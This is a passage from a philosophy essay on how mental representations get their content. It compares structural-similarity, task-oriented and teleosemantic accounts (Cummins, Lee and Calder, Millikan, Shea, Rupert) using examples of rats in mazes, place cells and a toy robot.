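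The two definitions of content disagree about the second version. On the first definition, the map is accurate, because the rat reaches the food and so the new maze meets the conditions for success. On the second, the map misrepresents the new maze, because it shows a corridor between A and B that does not exist, and so the maze does not have the layout the map specifies. The idea of overlap between target and content favours the second definition, which lets us say that the map is 83% accurate even though the rat's trip was a complete success.

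Neither definition alone makes the content about the training maze in particular, because a duplicate maze would have the same layout and lead to the same success. In Lee and Calder's example, the map also developed in response to the training maze. If this is meant to rule out the duplicate, the map's content depends partly on its history.

### Similarity as a cause of success

Gładziejewski and Miłkowski (2017) claim that structural similarity is causally relevant to success, meaning that how well a system does depends on how closely its internal structure resembles its surroundings. One might doubt this in the rat's case, because the missing corridor may cause the failure and the mismatch with the map may be irrelevant.

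We can check by changing the map as well as the maze. There are four combinations:

- If the map and the maze both have the corridor from A to the food, the rat eats after two corridors.
- If the map has it but the maze does not, the rat runs into a wall.
- If neither has it, the rat goes by B and C and eats after three corridors.
- If the maze has it but the map does not, the rat again goes by B and C.

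A missing corridor causes the rat to fail only when its map shows that corridor, so the mismatch does affect whether the rat succeeds. But when the map omits a corridor that exists, the rat only has to walk farther.

Whether the degree of similarity matters depends on which corridors are missing from the map. The rat's shortest route uses two of the six corridors, so if one corridor is missing at random, the route works with probability 4/6, or 67%. If two are missing, the probability is 6/15, or 40%, and if three are missing, it is 4/20, or 20%. On average, then, the rat does better with a more accurate map, which supports Gładziejewski and Miłkowski's claim. But not every improvement in the map helps the rat. Adding a corridor that the rat never uses makes the map more accurate without improving the rat's chances, because only similarity in the respects that bear on the task matters.

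### When the task is staying alive

Williams applies a similar idea to predictive processing, the theory that the brain predicts its sensory input with a *generative model*. He describes this model as a network whose structure resembles the causes of that input and the probabilities that connect them. The brain can reduce *prediction error*, the mismatch between predicted and actual input, by revising its predictions or by acting to make them come true. When the rat expects an opening and meets a wall, it can change its map or look for the opening a little further along.

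On this view, the rat's most basic task is to stay alive, and reducing prediction error is a way of doing so. This part of the theory comes from the neuroscientist Karl Friston. An animal can survive in only a small range of states, so it has to avoid states that are improbable for an animal of its kind. The improbability of a sensory state s relative to a model m is its *surprisal*:

surprisal = −log P(s | m)

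With base-2 logarithms, a state with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1, and one with probability 1/1024 has a surprisal of 10. Being under water has low surprisal for a trout and high surprisal for a rat. No animal can calculate its surprisal directly, because it would have to average over endless copies of itself in every possible state. Friston proposes that brains instead reduce a related quantity, *free energy*, which under simplifying assumptions amounts to prediction error over the long term.

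The brain predicts signals from inside the body as well as from the outside world, and its predictions about the body act as set points, like those on a thermostat. A rat that sat in a dark corner where nothing happens could reduce its prediction error about the outside world, but if it never ate, its hunger signals would depart further and further from their set points.

Williams, like Cummins, thinks a model's structure gives it its content. He adds that the brain models only what matters to the animal's survival, its "affective niche", a term he takes from Lisa Feldman Barrett. He also thinks we should judge a model's errors against its practical purpose. Scientific models are usually simplified and sometimes deliberately distorted, and we do not call them false for that reason. He is willing to accept contents that are less precise than the meanings of sentences.

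Judging accuracy by practical purpose is in tension with the view that content comes from structure. A model that predicted a predator behind every bush might keep a rat alive, but that would not make it accurate. In reply to a related worry, Williams argues that an animal could hardly act well in dangerous surroundings without recovering some of their objective structure. This is plausible, but it shows only that useful models are usually somewhat accurate. It would be clearer to say that the animal's needs determine which features of its surroundings the model should match, and that similarity determines how well it matches them.

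### Luck and useful inaccuracy

Sometimes an animal succeeds by luck. In the version of the maze without A–Food, the rat might run into the wall, wander off at random and find the food. If any success showed that the map's content fitted the maze, the map would count as accurate on this trip.

A task-oriented theorist can answer that success counts only when it depends on the correspondence. Once the rat is wandering at random, the map's link between A and the food no longer guides it, and without that link the rat would have had a reliable route through B and C. This is a good answer for a single lucky trip, but a less clear one if the luck lasts. Cummins notes that a coincidence can support selection or conditioning as well as a law of nature can, if it lasts long enough. If a wrong turn led to food on every trial for a year, the rat's later success would depend on a correspondence between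 that turn and the food, and we might then have to say that the content had changed.

A bigger problem is that an inaccurate representation can be more useful than an accurate one. Cummins's example is a field mouse that has to recognise hawks quickly. Crows are much more common than hawks, so a fast system that mistakes many crows for hawks may make more errors than a slow one. But the mouse may still be better off with the fast system if it never misses a hawk. An atlas map that leaves out many features may likewise be more useful than one too detailed to read. Cummins calls this the difference between *effectiveness* and *accuracy*.

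If a representation's content is whatever must hold for behaviour to succeed, it is hard to say that a representation succeeded despite being inaccurate. We could try to treat useful inaccuracy as accuracy about something else. The London Underground map distorts distances, but it accurately shows which stations are connected, which is what passengers need. Lee and Calder's requirement that correspondence be only as strong as the task demands deals with such cases. It does not help with the mouse, which only wastes time and energy each time it flees from a crow, and benefits instead from having a system that reacts quickly.

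So Lee and Calder's second definition is better. It defines content as how things are according to the structure, given how the structure guides the system. Whether acting on that content was worthwhile is a separate question. Unlike in Cummins's view, content still depends on how the system uses the structure. Cummins's other trout example shows why this matters. Light bends at the water's surface, so an insect just above it appears to be in the wrong place, but the trout's jumping routine corrects for this. If we gave the trout a visual system that represented the insect's true position, the routine would still apply its correction and the trout would miss. Cummins concludes that a correct representation need not be adaptive. But the original trout's jumping routine already treated each visual state as a sign of the insect's true position. If that is how the state guides the trout, there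 is a good case that the state was accurate all along. The case would be weaker if the trout used the same state for some other purpose without the correction.

### Whether naming the task presupposes content

Cummins's discussion of schess suggests a more basic objection. We cannot tell whether the program succeeded without knowing whether it was playing chess or schess, and we cannot know that without first interpreting its representations. A task-oriented theorist who uses success to determine content would therefore be arguing in a circle.

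Lee and Calder deny that their account presupposes content. They say that a structural representation explains behaviour when a system undertakes a task, the outcome depends on a component that resembles things relevant to the task, and success depends on the degree of resemblance. Calling the component accurate or inaccurate is then a way of describing this relation between the component, its target and the system's success. They compare this kind of explanation to explaining how tourists get around London by citing their use of an Underground map, and they think neither explanation presupposes content.

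The comparison does not remove the circularity, because a tourist who gets off at Victoria has succeeded only if she meant to go there, and what she meant depends on the contents of her thoughts. The objection applies to Lee and Calder's first condition, that the system undertakes a task, and the other two conditions do not resolve it.

The rat is an easier case than the tourist or the chess program, because we can tell whether it has eaten without interpreting anything in its brain. We can also measure how its chances of eating change when we alter the map or the maze. So using these facts to determine what the map is about is not circular, provided that eating is the rat's task. But we could also describe the footprints it leaves in the sawdust without interpreting its brain. What the rat wants cannot explain why eating is its task and leaving footprints is not, because wanting food is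 a state with content.

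## Using proper function to fix the target

A theory of proper function can identify the rat's task without mentioning what the rat wants. Natural selection preserved the navigation system because it got earlier rats fed, not because it made them leave footprints. Lee and Calder suggest that the two approaches could work together in roughly this way, with a theory like teleosemantics identifying the task and therefore the target.

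They leave open how function and structure would divide the work. There are at least three ways to do it:

- In the *target arrangement*, function fixes the target and structure fixes the content.
- In the *content arrangement*, structure makes the mechanism a representation and function fixes the content.
- In the *task arrangement*, function fixes the task, and the task and the structure together fix the content.

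Cummins holds a version of the target arrangement, and Shea has a detailed version of the task arrangement. The content arrangement is a hybrid account that uses teleosemantics as its theory of content.

### What the map is about in the new maze

Suppose the rat has learned one maze and is now in another, which is the same except that it lacks the corridor between junction A and the food. The rat's map still shows that corridor, so the rat runs into a wall.

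On the target arrangement, the navigation system has the function of representing the rat's surroundings, so when the rat is in the new maze, the new maze is the target. The map's content is just a layout with six corridors, which the training maze has and the new maze lacks. The map is therefore wrong when the rat uses it in the new maze, but it is no more about the training maze than about any other maze with the same layout.

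The content arrangement makes the map about the training maze, because learning preserved the links among the cells when they matched that maze and led the rat to food. The map is accurate, since the training maze has a corridor from A to the food. To explain what went wrong, we have to add that the rat is using the map in the wrong place, which is a claim about the target.

A hybrid theorist could avoid the addition by building the rat's location into the content. Millikan (2021), in *Review of Cummins Representations, Targets and Attitudes*, points out that a bee's dance is about a direction relative to the hive and the sun, although no part of the dance varies with either. On her view, the features all the dances share help represent what stays the same. Similarly, every use of the rat's map might represent the layout as the layout *here*, in which case the map would misrepresent the new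 maze. Millikan classifies representations by their shape and target together, and she thinks much of her disagreement with Cummins so far is about what to call a representation.

On the task arrangement, the rat's task is to get to places by running through its surroundings. This task makes the new maze the target and determines what matters about it, which is whether a rat can get from one place to the next. A link between two cells represents a path between two places, and the map is wrong about the new maze because no path leads from A to the food.

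All three arrangements let us say that the rat has made an error about the corridor from A to the food. They disagree over what the map is about only because the rat has moved. If somebody blocked that corridor in the training maze instead, the map would misrepresent the training maze on all three.

### Reading the map the wrong way round

The target and task arrangements lead to similar verdicts in the new maze but to different readings of the map. The training maze is symmetrical, in that swapping A with B and the food with junction C gives the same six corridors. Start–A and Start–B change places, as do A–Food and B–C, while A–B and C–Food stay as they are. The links among the rat's cells therefore fit the maze perfectly whether we take a certain cell to stand for the place with the food or for C.

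Suppose we move the food to C without changing the corridors. On the swapped reading, the map is right about every corridor and the food's location. But the rat still runs to the old place and finds nothing, because its brain does not use the map that way. If structure alone fixes the content, we have no reason to prefer the reading on which the map is mistaken.

Millikan makes this objection to Cummins in general terms, arguing that he lets the function of a representation determine its target but ignores how the system is designed to use the representation. His account can therefore count a use as correct even if the system breaks down in the attempt. On her view, the producer of a map has the function of making a map that its consumer can use, so function also determines the *projection rule*, which pairs parts of the map with parts of the world.

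Cummins could reply that the system's own scheme of representation settles the reading, but the scheme itself seems to depend on use, as with the chess matrix. If function fixes the reading as well as the target, we have replaced the target arrangement with something very close to the task arrangement.

### A maze that no ancestor mapped

The new maze raises a problem for any account that relies on proper function. A mechanism's function depends on what earlier mechanisms of its type did, but if an experimenter built the maze last week, none of them ever mapped it. The rat has only just arrived, so learning cannot yet supply the function either. It is therefore hard to see how anything in the rat could have the function of mapping this maze.

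Millikan (2021), in *Biofunctions*, begins her answer with an adding machine. The machine may return 237 on one occasion and 257,000 on the next, but in a more general sense it does the same thing both times by giving the sum of the numbers we put in. A mechanism like this has a *relational function*, meaning that its function is to produce something that stands in a certain relation to something else.

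Her main example is the mechanism that rearranges the pigment in a chameleon's skin. Its function is to make the skin match whatever the chameleon is sitting on. If the chameleon is on a brown branch, the mechanism has the *adapted function* of turning the skin brown, but only while the chameleon stays there. It has this function even if no earlier chameleon ever sat on anything of quite that shade. Roloff, in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions*, notes that real chameleons may also change colour to signal to one another, but the example works whether or not they do.

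The brown skin itself has a *derived function*, which is to hide the chameleon from predators. On Roloff's definition, a product has some further effect as a derived function if:

1. its producer has the functions of making the product and of bringing about the further effect,
2. the producer brings about the further effect by first making the product, and
3. the producer made this product in approximately the way that explains how such producers succeeded in the past.

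The rat's navigation system has the relational function of producing links among place cells that match the layout of whatever place the rat is moving through. When the rat is in the new maze, the system has the adapted function of producing links that match that maze, and the links have the derived function of guiding the rat through it. The system thus acquires a new target each time the rat enters a new place, although its relational function is as old as rats' navigation systems.

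The system's functions should be described relationally, not listed one maze at a time. Five places make ten pairs, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sets of corridors among them, and no lineage of rats needs to have encountered them all. But Millikan allows an exception. If an adding machine looked up every sum in a huge table, it would not be using a general principle, and a relational description would not explain how it adds. The relational description is therefore justified for rats only if they form maps by some general method. The recordings from the reconfigurable maze suggest that they do, since the sequences adapted to each new layout.

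Relational functions also deal with one of Cummins's worries about Dretske's theory. Cummins thinks that the function to indicate something comes closer to defining a representation's target than to defining its content, but he objects that types of state have such functions, while only particular uses of a representation have targets. A relational function belongs to a type of mechanism, and together with the rat's location it determines a target for each use. Cummins's own view seems to have the same form, since he holds that a mechanism's function and the state of the world together fix the target.

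### An old map in a new place

The rat that runs into the wall is using links it formed in the training maze. It is like a chameleon that has just stepped off a brown branch onto a green leaf. The chameleon's skin is still brown because of the branch, but its color-changing mechanism now has the adapted function of turning the skin green. Similarly, the training maze explains why the rat has the links it does, but its navigation system now has the function of matching the new maze. The training maze corresponds to the content in Lee and Calder's example, and the new maze corresponds to the target.

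The success of earlier rats is better explained by their maps matching the place where they used them, as it was at the time, than by their maps matching the place as it was when they learned it. One might object that natural selection could equally have favoured either match, since most ancestral rats learned and used their maps in the same place. But if a branch fell across a run after a rat had learned it, the rat did well only if its links matched the changed run. When a rat plans a route while resting, the relevant place is the one it will run through, not the one where it is lying.

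Roloff's third condition includes the words "approximately the way" to allow for mistakes. A product can have a function it cannot perform, as a diseased heart does. Millikan attributes the product's inability to the unusual conditions in which its producer worked. If only well-made maps had derived functions, a badly made map would not be supposed to match anything, so it could not be wrong.

Roloff admits that the degree of approximation is undefined, and one difficult case is already in dispute. Some drugs release dopamine whether or not an animal has been rewarded, and so strengthen whatever neural connections led it to take the drug. Garson and Papineau argue that these connections do not get derived functions from the normal learning system. Roloff replies that they do, because dopamine still strengthens connections in the usual way and only the cause of its release is abnormal. If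 a drug had strengthened a rat's links to an empty corner in this way, then on Roloff's view we could say that the links are still supposed to guide the rat to something rewarding but fail to do so. Roloff's description seems better, though it would be less convincing if the drug had also changed how the connections form.

Garson doubts more generally that derived functions can explain new contents outside narrow limits, since a bee can dance about a new direction but never about communism. Roloff answers that these limits are specific to bee dances. A mechanism for forming concepts might have the function of producing a concept of whatever a person has just come across, including democracy. Kingsbury, in *A Proper Understanding of Millikan*, also maintains that the details of Millikan's theory answer the problem of novel mental states. The rat does not need such a flexible mechanism, because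 its map only has to represent layouts. A system whose function is to match layouts can have any new maze as its target.

Novelty is still a problem if the producer itself is new. Roloff acknowledges that a product gets a derived function only from a producer that already has functions. If a mutation gave one rat a mapping system unlike anything in its ancestors, the rat's maps would at first have no derived functions, and so no targets under this method.

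### How much the task includes

We can use a relational function to find the target only when we know which function to use. The navigation system matches the layout of the rat's surroundings, which helps the rat reach food and so survive. Millikan thinks that biological traits usually have a series of proper functions like this, and that no single one is ever *the* function.

Each function in the series gives a different target. If the function is to map the surroundings, the target is the whole layout. If it is to reach food, the target includes only what bears on the route to the food. If it is to survive, the target includes anything that might kill the rat. The table shows when the map would be in error for each function, assuming the rat takes the shortest route on its map.

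| What the rat meets | Function: map the surroundings | Function: reach food | Function: survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| No corridor from A to B, but the rat eats | error | no error | no error |
| No corridor from A to the food | error | error | error if the delay is dangerous |
| Every corridor as shown, but a snake beside the food | no error | no error | error |

Survival is a poor choice of function. A rat's map of a maze does not become inaccurate when a snake arrives, and a map that shows a corridor where there is a wall is still wrong there even if the wall keeps the rat away from the snake. Reaching food is a better choice, but the target would then change when the rat is looking for water or running from a cat, even though it is using the same links in the same maze.

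Millikan's *descriptive generality requirement* helps here. The requirement is to describe a function in the most general way that explains how the trait performs it. She takes an example from the philosopher Elliott Sober, in which fruit flies live in great heat for many generations and evolve thick skins. The skins would also protect the flies from cold in the same way, by slowing the exchange of heat. Their function is therefore insulation, and protection from heat is only one case of it. Likewise, a heart helps its owner to wiggle her toes, but only because it supplies all her organs with oxygen and nutrients.

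By the same reasoning, the rat's map helps it to reach food because it shows how to get from place to place. It helps the rat find water and avoid cats in the same way, so mapping the surroundings is the more general description. Millikan does not discuss maps when she sets out her requirement, and the requirement does not remove the later functions in the series, which we still need to decide how detailed the map is supposed to be. The links can leave out cracks in the floor without being wrong, because cracks made no difference to how earlier rats got about. The most plausible target is therefore the set of routes through the surroundings that a rat could use. If that is the target, leaving out the corridor from A to B is an error, but it does no harm on a trip that doesn't use that corridor.

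### Which arrangements are stable

A hybrid theorist has some protection from the problem of grain because, in the content arrangement, function can select only a content that the structure of the map matches. The links among the cells match corridors but not the presence of snakes, so even a theorist who chose survival as the function could not make the map about snakes. But the content arrangement gives the wrong result in the new maze unless we add a target or build "here" into the content. Adding a relational function solves this and gives a stable combination, in which the history of learning makes the map about the training maze and the relational function makes the new maze its target.

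The task-oriented account depends more on the choice of function, because changing the task can change both the target and the content. If content is whatever success requires and the task is survival, the content includes the absence of snakes. The account is stable if the task is navigation and the content is limited to what the map's links represent, given how the navigation system uses them. It then explains why the rat hits the wall without making the map about the training maze in particular. To distinguish the training maze from an exact duplicate, a theorist must add the history of learning, which makes the account almost the same as a hybrid account with a target.

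## Shea's theory of task functions and exploited correspondences

If a system's function determines its task, and the task and the system's structure together determine the content, we need to know which of the system's many effects are tasks and which of the structure's many relations to the world help determine the content. Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* is the most fully developed attempt to answer both questions. His theory covers states like the rat's place cells and the signals that steer our limbs, but not beliefs, desires or conscious states, which he thinks need a different theory. He calls it *varitel semantics* because the functions and relations can vary from case to case. It develops his infotel semantics but does not give consumers a special role in determining content.

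### Task functions

A squirrel raiding a bird feeder crawls along a thin branch, struggles with the wind, and tries again from the ground if it falls. It gets the nuts in spite of these obstacles. This is the kind of outcome that Shea calls robust. On his definition, an output F of a system S is a *robust outcome function* if:

1. S produces F in response to a range of different inputs, and
2. it does so in a range of different relevant external conditions.

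An output can be a movement, an action or a consequence of an action. A ball that constantly shakes itself would reach the bottom of a shallow crater from many starting points, but it fails the first condition because it shakes regardless of what happens around it.

The other half of the definition concerns history. F is a *stabilised function* of S if at least one of three processes has systematically stabilised the production of F:

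1. natural selection, where producing F contributed directly to the evolutionary success of systems of S's kind,
2. learning, where producing F contributed to S's disposition to produce it again, or
3. persistence, where S is an organism and producing F contributed directly to keeping it in existence.

F is a *task function* of S if it is a robust outcome function and either a stabilised function or something that somebody intentionally designed S to produce. Shea sets design aside when he explains where content first comes from, because a designer's intentions already have content.

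The word "directly" narrows the definition. When a macaque picks up a grape, moving its arm and getting the grape both help to explain why it keeps behaving this way, but only getting the grape does so directly. The definition also excludes side effects, such as the footprints our rat leaves in the sawdust.

The robustness condition explains why it is useful to mention distant things. A rat may reach the same food by different routes and in response to different sights, so its trips have their destination in common. Shea thinks that for a gun's firing pin, by contrast, we lose nothing by describing each step in terms of the one before it.

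One of the three stabilising processes can operate without the others. A rat that learns to press a lever for electrical stimulation of its brain's reward centres acquires a new task function, although pressing the lever does nothing for its survival or reproduction. Learning can also supply a function quickly. Getting to a certain place in a new maze becomes one of a rat's task functions once it has found food there and learned to return, but not when it first arrives. Shea's theory can attribute this function directly, whereas Millikan has to derive it from an older mechanism.

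### Correlation and structural correspondence

Two kinds of relation can give an internal state its content. One is correlation. A thing a being in state F carries *correlational information* about b being in state G if

P(Gb | Fa) ≠ P(Gb).

This condition is very easy to meet, and some correlations are useless to an animal because they do not extend to new cases. Shea therefore defines *exploitable* correlational information more narrowly. For some regions D and D′, when a is in D and b is in D′, F must either raise the probability of G throughout or lower it throughout, and it must do so "for a univocal reason", meaning the same reason in every case. Suppose a certain shade of green is a sign of harmful bacteria on meat and, by coincidence, of a plant toxin in leaves. Someone who falls ill from green meat and then avoids green leaves makes the right choice only by accident, because the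 two correlations have different causes.

A correlation can also link a range of states to a range of conditions, as the number of rings in a tree correlates with its age. Someone who has learned the rule from a few trees can apply it to a tree with 42 rings, even if she has never seen one with that number of rings before.

The other relation is *structural correspondence*. Let V be a relation among vehicles and H a relation among things in the world. There is a structural correspondence between them if some function f maps the vehicles onto the things and, for all i and j,

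V(vᵢ, vⱼ) ↔ H(f(vᵢ), f(vⱼ)).

The implication holds in both directions, so this condition is stricter than a homomorphism as we defined it earlier, although two vehicles can still map to the same thing. Shea treats the exact match as an idealisation and allows a correspondence to be only approximate when the system relies on it.

This condition is also too easy to meet if any set of pairs counts as a relation. A structural correspondence is *exploitable* only if:

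1. V is a relation to which processing in the system is systematically sensitive, and
2. H and the things it relates are significant to the system, given its task functions.

Vervet monkeys' alarm calls provide an example of a correspondence that is not exploited. Eagles are usually higher off the ground than leopards, and leopards are higher than snakes, so we can define a relation among the three calls that matches this order. But a monkey that hears the eagle call responds to it without comparing it with the other two, so the match is of no use to the monkey.

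### Relations that explain directly

Many relations are exploitable, but on Shea's theory a relation determines content only if it plays an *unmediated* role in explaining how the system performs its task functions. This means explaining how the outcomes became stabilised, how the system produces them robustly, or both. A relation's role is mediated if the explanation also needs a further relation, between what the first relation picks out and something else.

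Shea defines *unmediated explanatory information*, or UE information, as the exploitable correlational information carried by a system's components that plays an unmediated role in explaining, through those components implementing an algorithm, the system's performance of its task functions. A component that carries UE information about a condition represents that condition. Similarly, if an exploitable correspondence between a relation V on vehicles and a relation H on the things they correspond to plays this unmediated role, then V holding between two vehicles represents that H holds between the corresponding things.

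Shea illustrates the idea with a toy robot that moves along a line and stops at a power source. The activity of one component, r, varies with the robot's position, while another, t, sets where the robot will stop. The robot subtracts r from t to get δ, and another component, a, converts δ into wheel speed. At first t changes at random from time to time, so the robot goes to one place after another. When it happens to recharge, t becomes fixed, and from then on the robot returns to the power source from wherever it is. Reaching the power source is thus a robust outcome that learning has stabilised.

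Suppose the power source is 8 metres along the line and t is fixed at 8.

| Robot's position | r | δ = t − r | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m | 3 | 5 | fast, forwards |
| 7 m | 7 | 1 | slow, forwards |
| 8 m | 8 | 0 | none |
| 10 m | 10 | −2 | backwards |

The subtraction gets the robot to the power source because r correlates with its position, t with the location of the power source, and δ with the distance between them. These are therefore the contents of r, t and δ, and a represents the robot's velocity. If a fault makes r 2 too high, δ falls to zero at 6 metres and the robot stops short. We can explain the failure by saying r misrepresented the robot's position.

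If a lamp at one end made the line steadily dimmer towards the other, r would also correlate with brightness. But to explain how this correlation gets the robot to the power source, we would have to add that brightness varies with position. The role of brightness is mediated, so r does not represent it. For the same reason, r does not represent the activity of the robot's own sensors.

This also answers the worry that we cannot identify a system's task without first interpreting its representations. Shea starts with a causal explanation of how the robot came to reach the power source reliably, rather than looking for the contents that would make best sense of its behaviour. The correlations in that explanation fix the contents of the robot's representations.

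He adds a fallible test for finding UE information. A good candidate is the correlation that would most increase the system's chance of performing its task function if strengthened, and most reduce it if weakened. We can apply this to the rat that chooses among four corners, where the fullest feeder is usually under a lamp. Suppose the warmest corner has the most food on nine days out of ten. If the rat's neurons tracked warmth perfectly, it would find the fullest feeder 90% of the time. If they tracked food perfectly, it would always find it. The test therefore favours food, as Millikan's theory does, but doesn't require us to identify a consumer. This matters in real brains, where signals often pass through several areas and loop back, and it can be hard to identify a single consumer for a given signal.

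### When the links between place cells represent nearness

Place cells in a rat's hippocampus both correlate with places and correspond structurally to how those places are laid out. A single place cell's activity correlates with the rat's being in a certain place. The rat could use this correlation to learn to pull a lever in the north-east corner without using any relation between cells. The cells are also not physically arranged like the places they respond to. If the rat used only the correlations of single cells, it would represent where it is but not how places are spatially related.

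As the rat explores, cells that fire one after another probably become linked, so that one tends to activate the next. These links correspond to which places are close together, but that correspondence is still not enough for them to represent anything. A rat's links could match the layout of its box perfectly while the rest of its brain responded only to whichever cell marks its current position. An experimenter could work out the layout from the links, but scrambling them would not change where the rat goes. Processing in this rat is not sensitive to co-activation, so the correspondence is not exploitable and the links do not represent anything.

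Suppose instead that the rat takes the route whose sequence of cells reaches the food soonest. Co-activation now affects which route the rat takes, and the chosen route is short because cells that activate one another correspond to nearby places. This correspondence directly explains how the rat gets to the food from different starting points. So, on Shea's theory, one cell activating another represents that the two corresponding places are close together.

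The correlations determine which places these are. Four cells linked in a ring fit the corners of a square box in eight ways, but only one of these agrees with the correlations that the rat uses to tell where it is and when it has arrived. A cell that occasionally fires in the wrong corner still represents the same place, because the stray firings do not help explain how the rat gets fed. Once the links are in use, a new cell that did not respond to any location could still represent a place through its links to the other cells alone.

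On Shea's account, bee dances carry UE information about nectar but are not structural representations. The angle between two dances matches the angle between two directions of flight, but a bee that follows a dance responds to that dance alone. By contrast, a toy car steered by a groove exploits the distances between positions in the groove, because its turning wheels move a pin along the groove and the car relies on those distances to keep its place. If the car constantly detected its position instead, it would not be exploiting the distances, even though the groove would match the road just as well.

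Heemskerk and Piccinini worry that Shea's stricter notion of structural representation may conflict with the dominant view in the sciences of the mind. But a looser notion would not distinguish a rat that uses its links to choose a route from one that ignores them, and that difference seems important for explaining how rats find their way.

### Recordings of rats about to set off

Whether real rats use their links in this way is an empirical question. Shea cites, among other evidence, an experiment by Brad Pfeiffer and David Foster (2013) on place cells in rats that had already found a reward at a particular location. Before the rats moved, their place cells fired in sequences that led to that location. The rats could get there from various starting points and by various routes, which is the robustness that a task function requires. Ólafsdóttir and colleagues (2015) found similar sequences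 leading to a place where the animals could see food, so the sequences do not depend on an earlier reward at that place.

These findings show that the sequences occur at the right time and lead to the right place, but not that the rat chooses a route by comparing them. Shea introduces the comparison as a simplification, and thinks the search probably runs across the whole array of cells at once. In most of the models he mentions, activity spreads outwards from the cell for the rewarded place. Such a search would still use the links, so it would support his conclusion equally well.

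Alternatively, another part of the brain might choose the route, and the place cells might merely reflect that choice. The recordings could look the same even though the links between the cells played no part in the decision. Ruling this out would require changing the links without changing where each cell fires. For example, an experimenter might slow the connections along a short route until its sequence took longer than that of a longer route. If the rat then switched to the longer route, that would be good evidence that it uses co-activation as a guide to distance.

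Some research on people comes a little closer to this. Charest and colleagues (2014) found that people differ in which objects they judge to be similar, and that these differences go with differences in how similar their patterns of brain activity for those objects are. Shea thinks this makes it likely that people base their judgements on the distance between the patterns. The evidence is correlational, but it connects a relation among vehicles with differences in behaviour.

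### How much indeterminacy remains

Shea's theory excludes *small, dark, moving thing* as the content of the frog's signal. If we explain how snapping became stabilised by saying that the signal correlated with such things, we have to add that they were usually nutritious. The signal's correlation with nutritious flying objects explains the stabilisation without that addition. Martínez pointed out that the snaps brought the same total benefit under either description. This does not affect Shea's argument, because he compares how directly the correlations explain the benefit, not how large it was.

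The theory also has to exclude from the content of the frog's representation the many other conditions on which its success depended, such as normal gravity and the absence of poison. Shea replies that a causal explanation does not normally mention every relevant detail or every obstacle that failed to occur. This is true of the explanations scientists give, but what they leave out may depend partly on their interests. Shea assumes that facts about what causally explains what are objective, and adds that if they are not, every science has the same problem. This seems fair, although it means that the contents his theory assigns can be only as definite as causal explanations are.

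When a system has several components, the need for each to do a different job further narrows what each could represent. In an experiment by Mante and colleagues (2013), macaques watched moving red and green dots. A cue told them whether to report the main colour or the main direction of movement, which they did with an eye movement to earn juice. Activity in a prefrontal network varied along one dimension with colour and along another with movement, and the cue determined which of the two drove the choice.

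The better explanation of this activity is that one dimension represents colour, another represents movement and the cue signal represents the current rule. If all of the activity merely represented which way to look for juice, with varying reliability, we could not explain how the monkey works out the answer. This explanation does not settle whether a given state represents that most of the dots are red or that the middle of the screen is mostly red. Shea accepts this, because nothing the monkey does in the task depends on the difference.

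### Being wrong most of the time

On Shea's theory, a state can represent something even if it is usually wrong. Many prey animals dart away from noises, few of which come from predators. Suppose a predator is nearby 0.1% of the time overall, but 2% of the time when a certain alarm state occurs. A predator is then twenty times more likely than usual when the state occurs, but the state is still wrong 98% of the time. Darting away became stabilised because it saved the animal in some of the other 2% of cases, and the state's correlation with predators explains how it did so. The state therefore represents a predator, and misrepresents whenever there is none.

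Shea's theory explains why Cummins's field mouse makes a mistake when it flees from a crow, even though the mouse is better off with a fast system that mistakes many crows for hawks. Hawks, not crows, explain why the response became stabilised. If content were whatever must hold for the mouse to come to no harm, fleeing from a crow might not involve any mistake.

A constant bias is harder for Shea's theory to accommodate. People who put on prism goggles that shift everything they see by 15 degrees at first miss what they reach for by nearly that much. Their visual states were stabilised without goggles, so we can say these states now misrepresent where things are. After repeated trials, their reaches become accurate again. If learning continues to stabilise the new arrangement, the same visual states may come to represent the shifted positions correctly.

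A state probably could not have been biased in this way all along. Imagine an animal whose signal for approaching objects has always occurred when they were 10 metres away, and which has always dodged at the right moment because of it. The correlation with 10 metres explains the dodging, so on Shea's conditions the signal is accurate, even if we might want to say that it means *8 metres* and errs on the side of caution. To call it biased, we would have to find another task, such as jumping a gap, in which the animal's success depends on treating the same signal as a sign of 8 metres. The theory therefore allows a representation to be wrong nearly always, or consistently wrong in some circumstances, but not wrong on every occasion that gave it its content. Anyone who thinks that evolution can favour a thoroughly false picture of the world will find this too restrictive.

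### Whether the theory needs a target

Shea's theory is task-oriented because it makes content depend on what explains a system's performance of its tasks. It is a hybrid in Martínez's sense because it combines correlation and structural resemblance with an account of function whose historical part comes from teleosemantics. But it is not a hybrid in Lee and Calder's sense, because the same conditions determine both whether something is a representation and what it represents.

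These conditions do not mention a target, and often they do not need one. The robot's component r represents where the robot is now, so we can tell whether r is accurate by checking the robot's current position. Similarly, if somebody blocks a corridor in the training maze, we can check the rat's map against that maze.

The difficulty comes when the rat uses its old map in a new maze. If the cells represent places in the training maze, we need a target to explain the rat's mistake, as in the content arrangement. We could do without a target if the correlation between the cells and places extended to the new maze for the same reason as before, for instance because the cells respond to the same arrangement of walls. The cells would then represent places in whichever maze the rat was in, and its mistake would be in the link between A and the food. Whether the correlation extends in this way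 depends on how the cells work. If it does not, Shea's theory needs either a separate notion of target or something like Millikan's relational functions.

### Rupert's objection

Rupert (2021), whose symposium paper on the book is subtitled *Content without Function*, objects that Shea gives success and failure too large a role in cognitive science. Meteorologists do not try to explain hurricanes as failures or sunny days as successes, though hurricanes are bad for us and sunny days are pleasant. Similarly, Rupert thinks, cognitive scientists try to explain why people's behaviour departs from the *null hypothesis*, the assumption that two things are unrelated. If reading a page made no difference to us, our later written answers to questions about it would not correlate with the text. They do correlate, and psychologists want to know which processes connect the two. The explanation does not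 depend on whether a parent would call the result a good or bad mark.

Some behaviour that psychologists explain with representations does not seem to be a success or a failure. People who have seen the word "stamp" too briefly to notice it are more likely to write "lamp" when asked to list pieces of furniture. Others throw a broken can-opener across the room in frustration, or have the delusion that they are dead. Judging such behaviour by the person's goals would presuppose content, because goals already have it. Rupert doubts that biological needs such as food and shelter can explain the doodles on his notebook. He also doubts that success in more complex behaviour can be defined as the brain's computing a precise function, because he thinks the brain is often too noisy and improvised.

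He would replace functions with statistics. Suppose an internal state has often been active in a person when Pat was in the room. We can measure how strongly the state has correlated with Pat's presence in the past, then check how much this correlation helps to predict whether the person greets Pat today. Learning and natural selection could be further variables in the model, each accounting for some of the person's behaviour. The state's history would still matter, but we would not have to count anything as a success.

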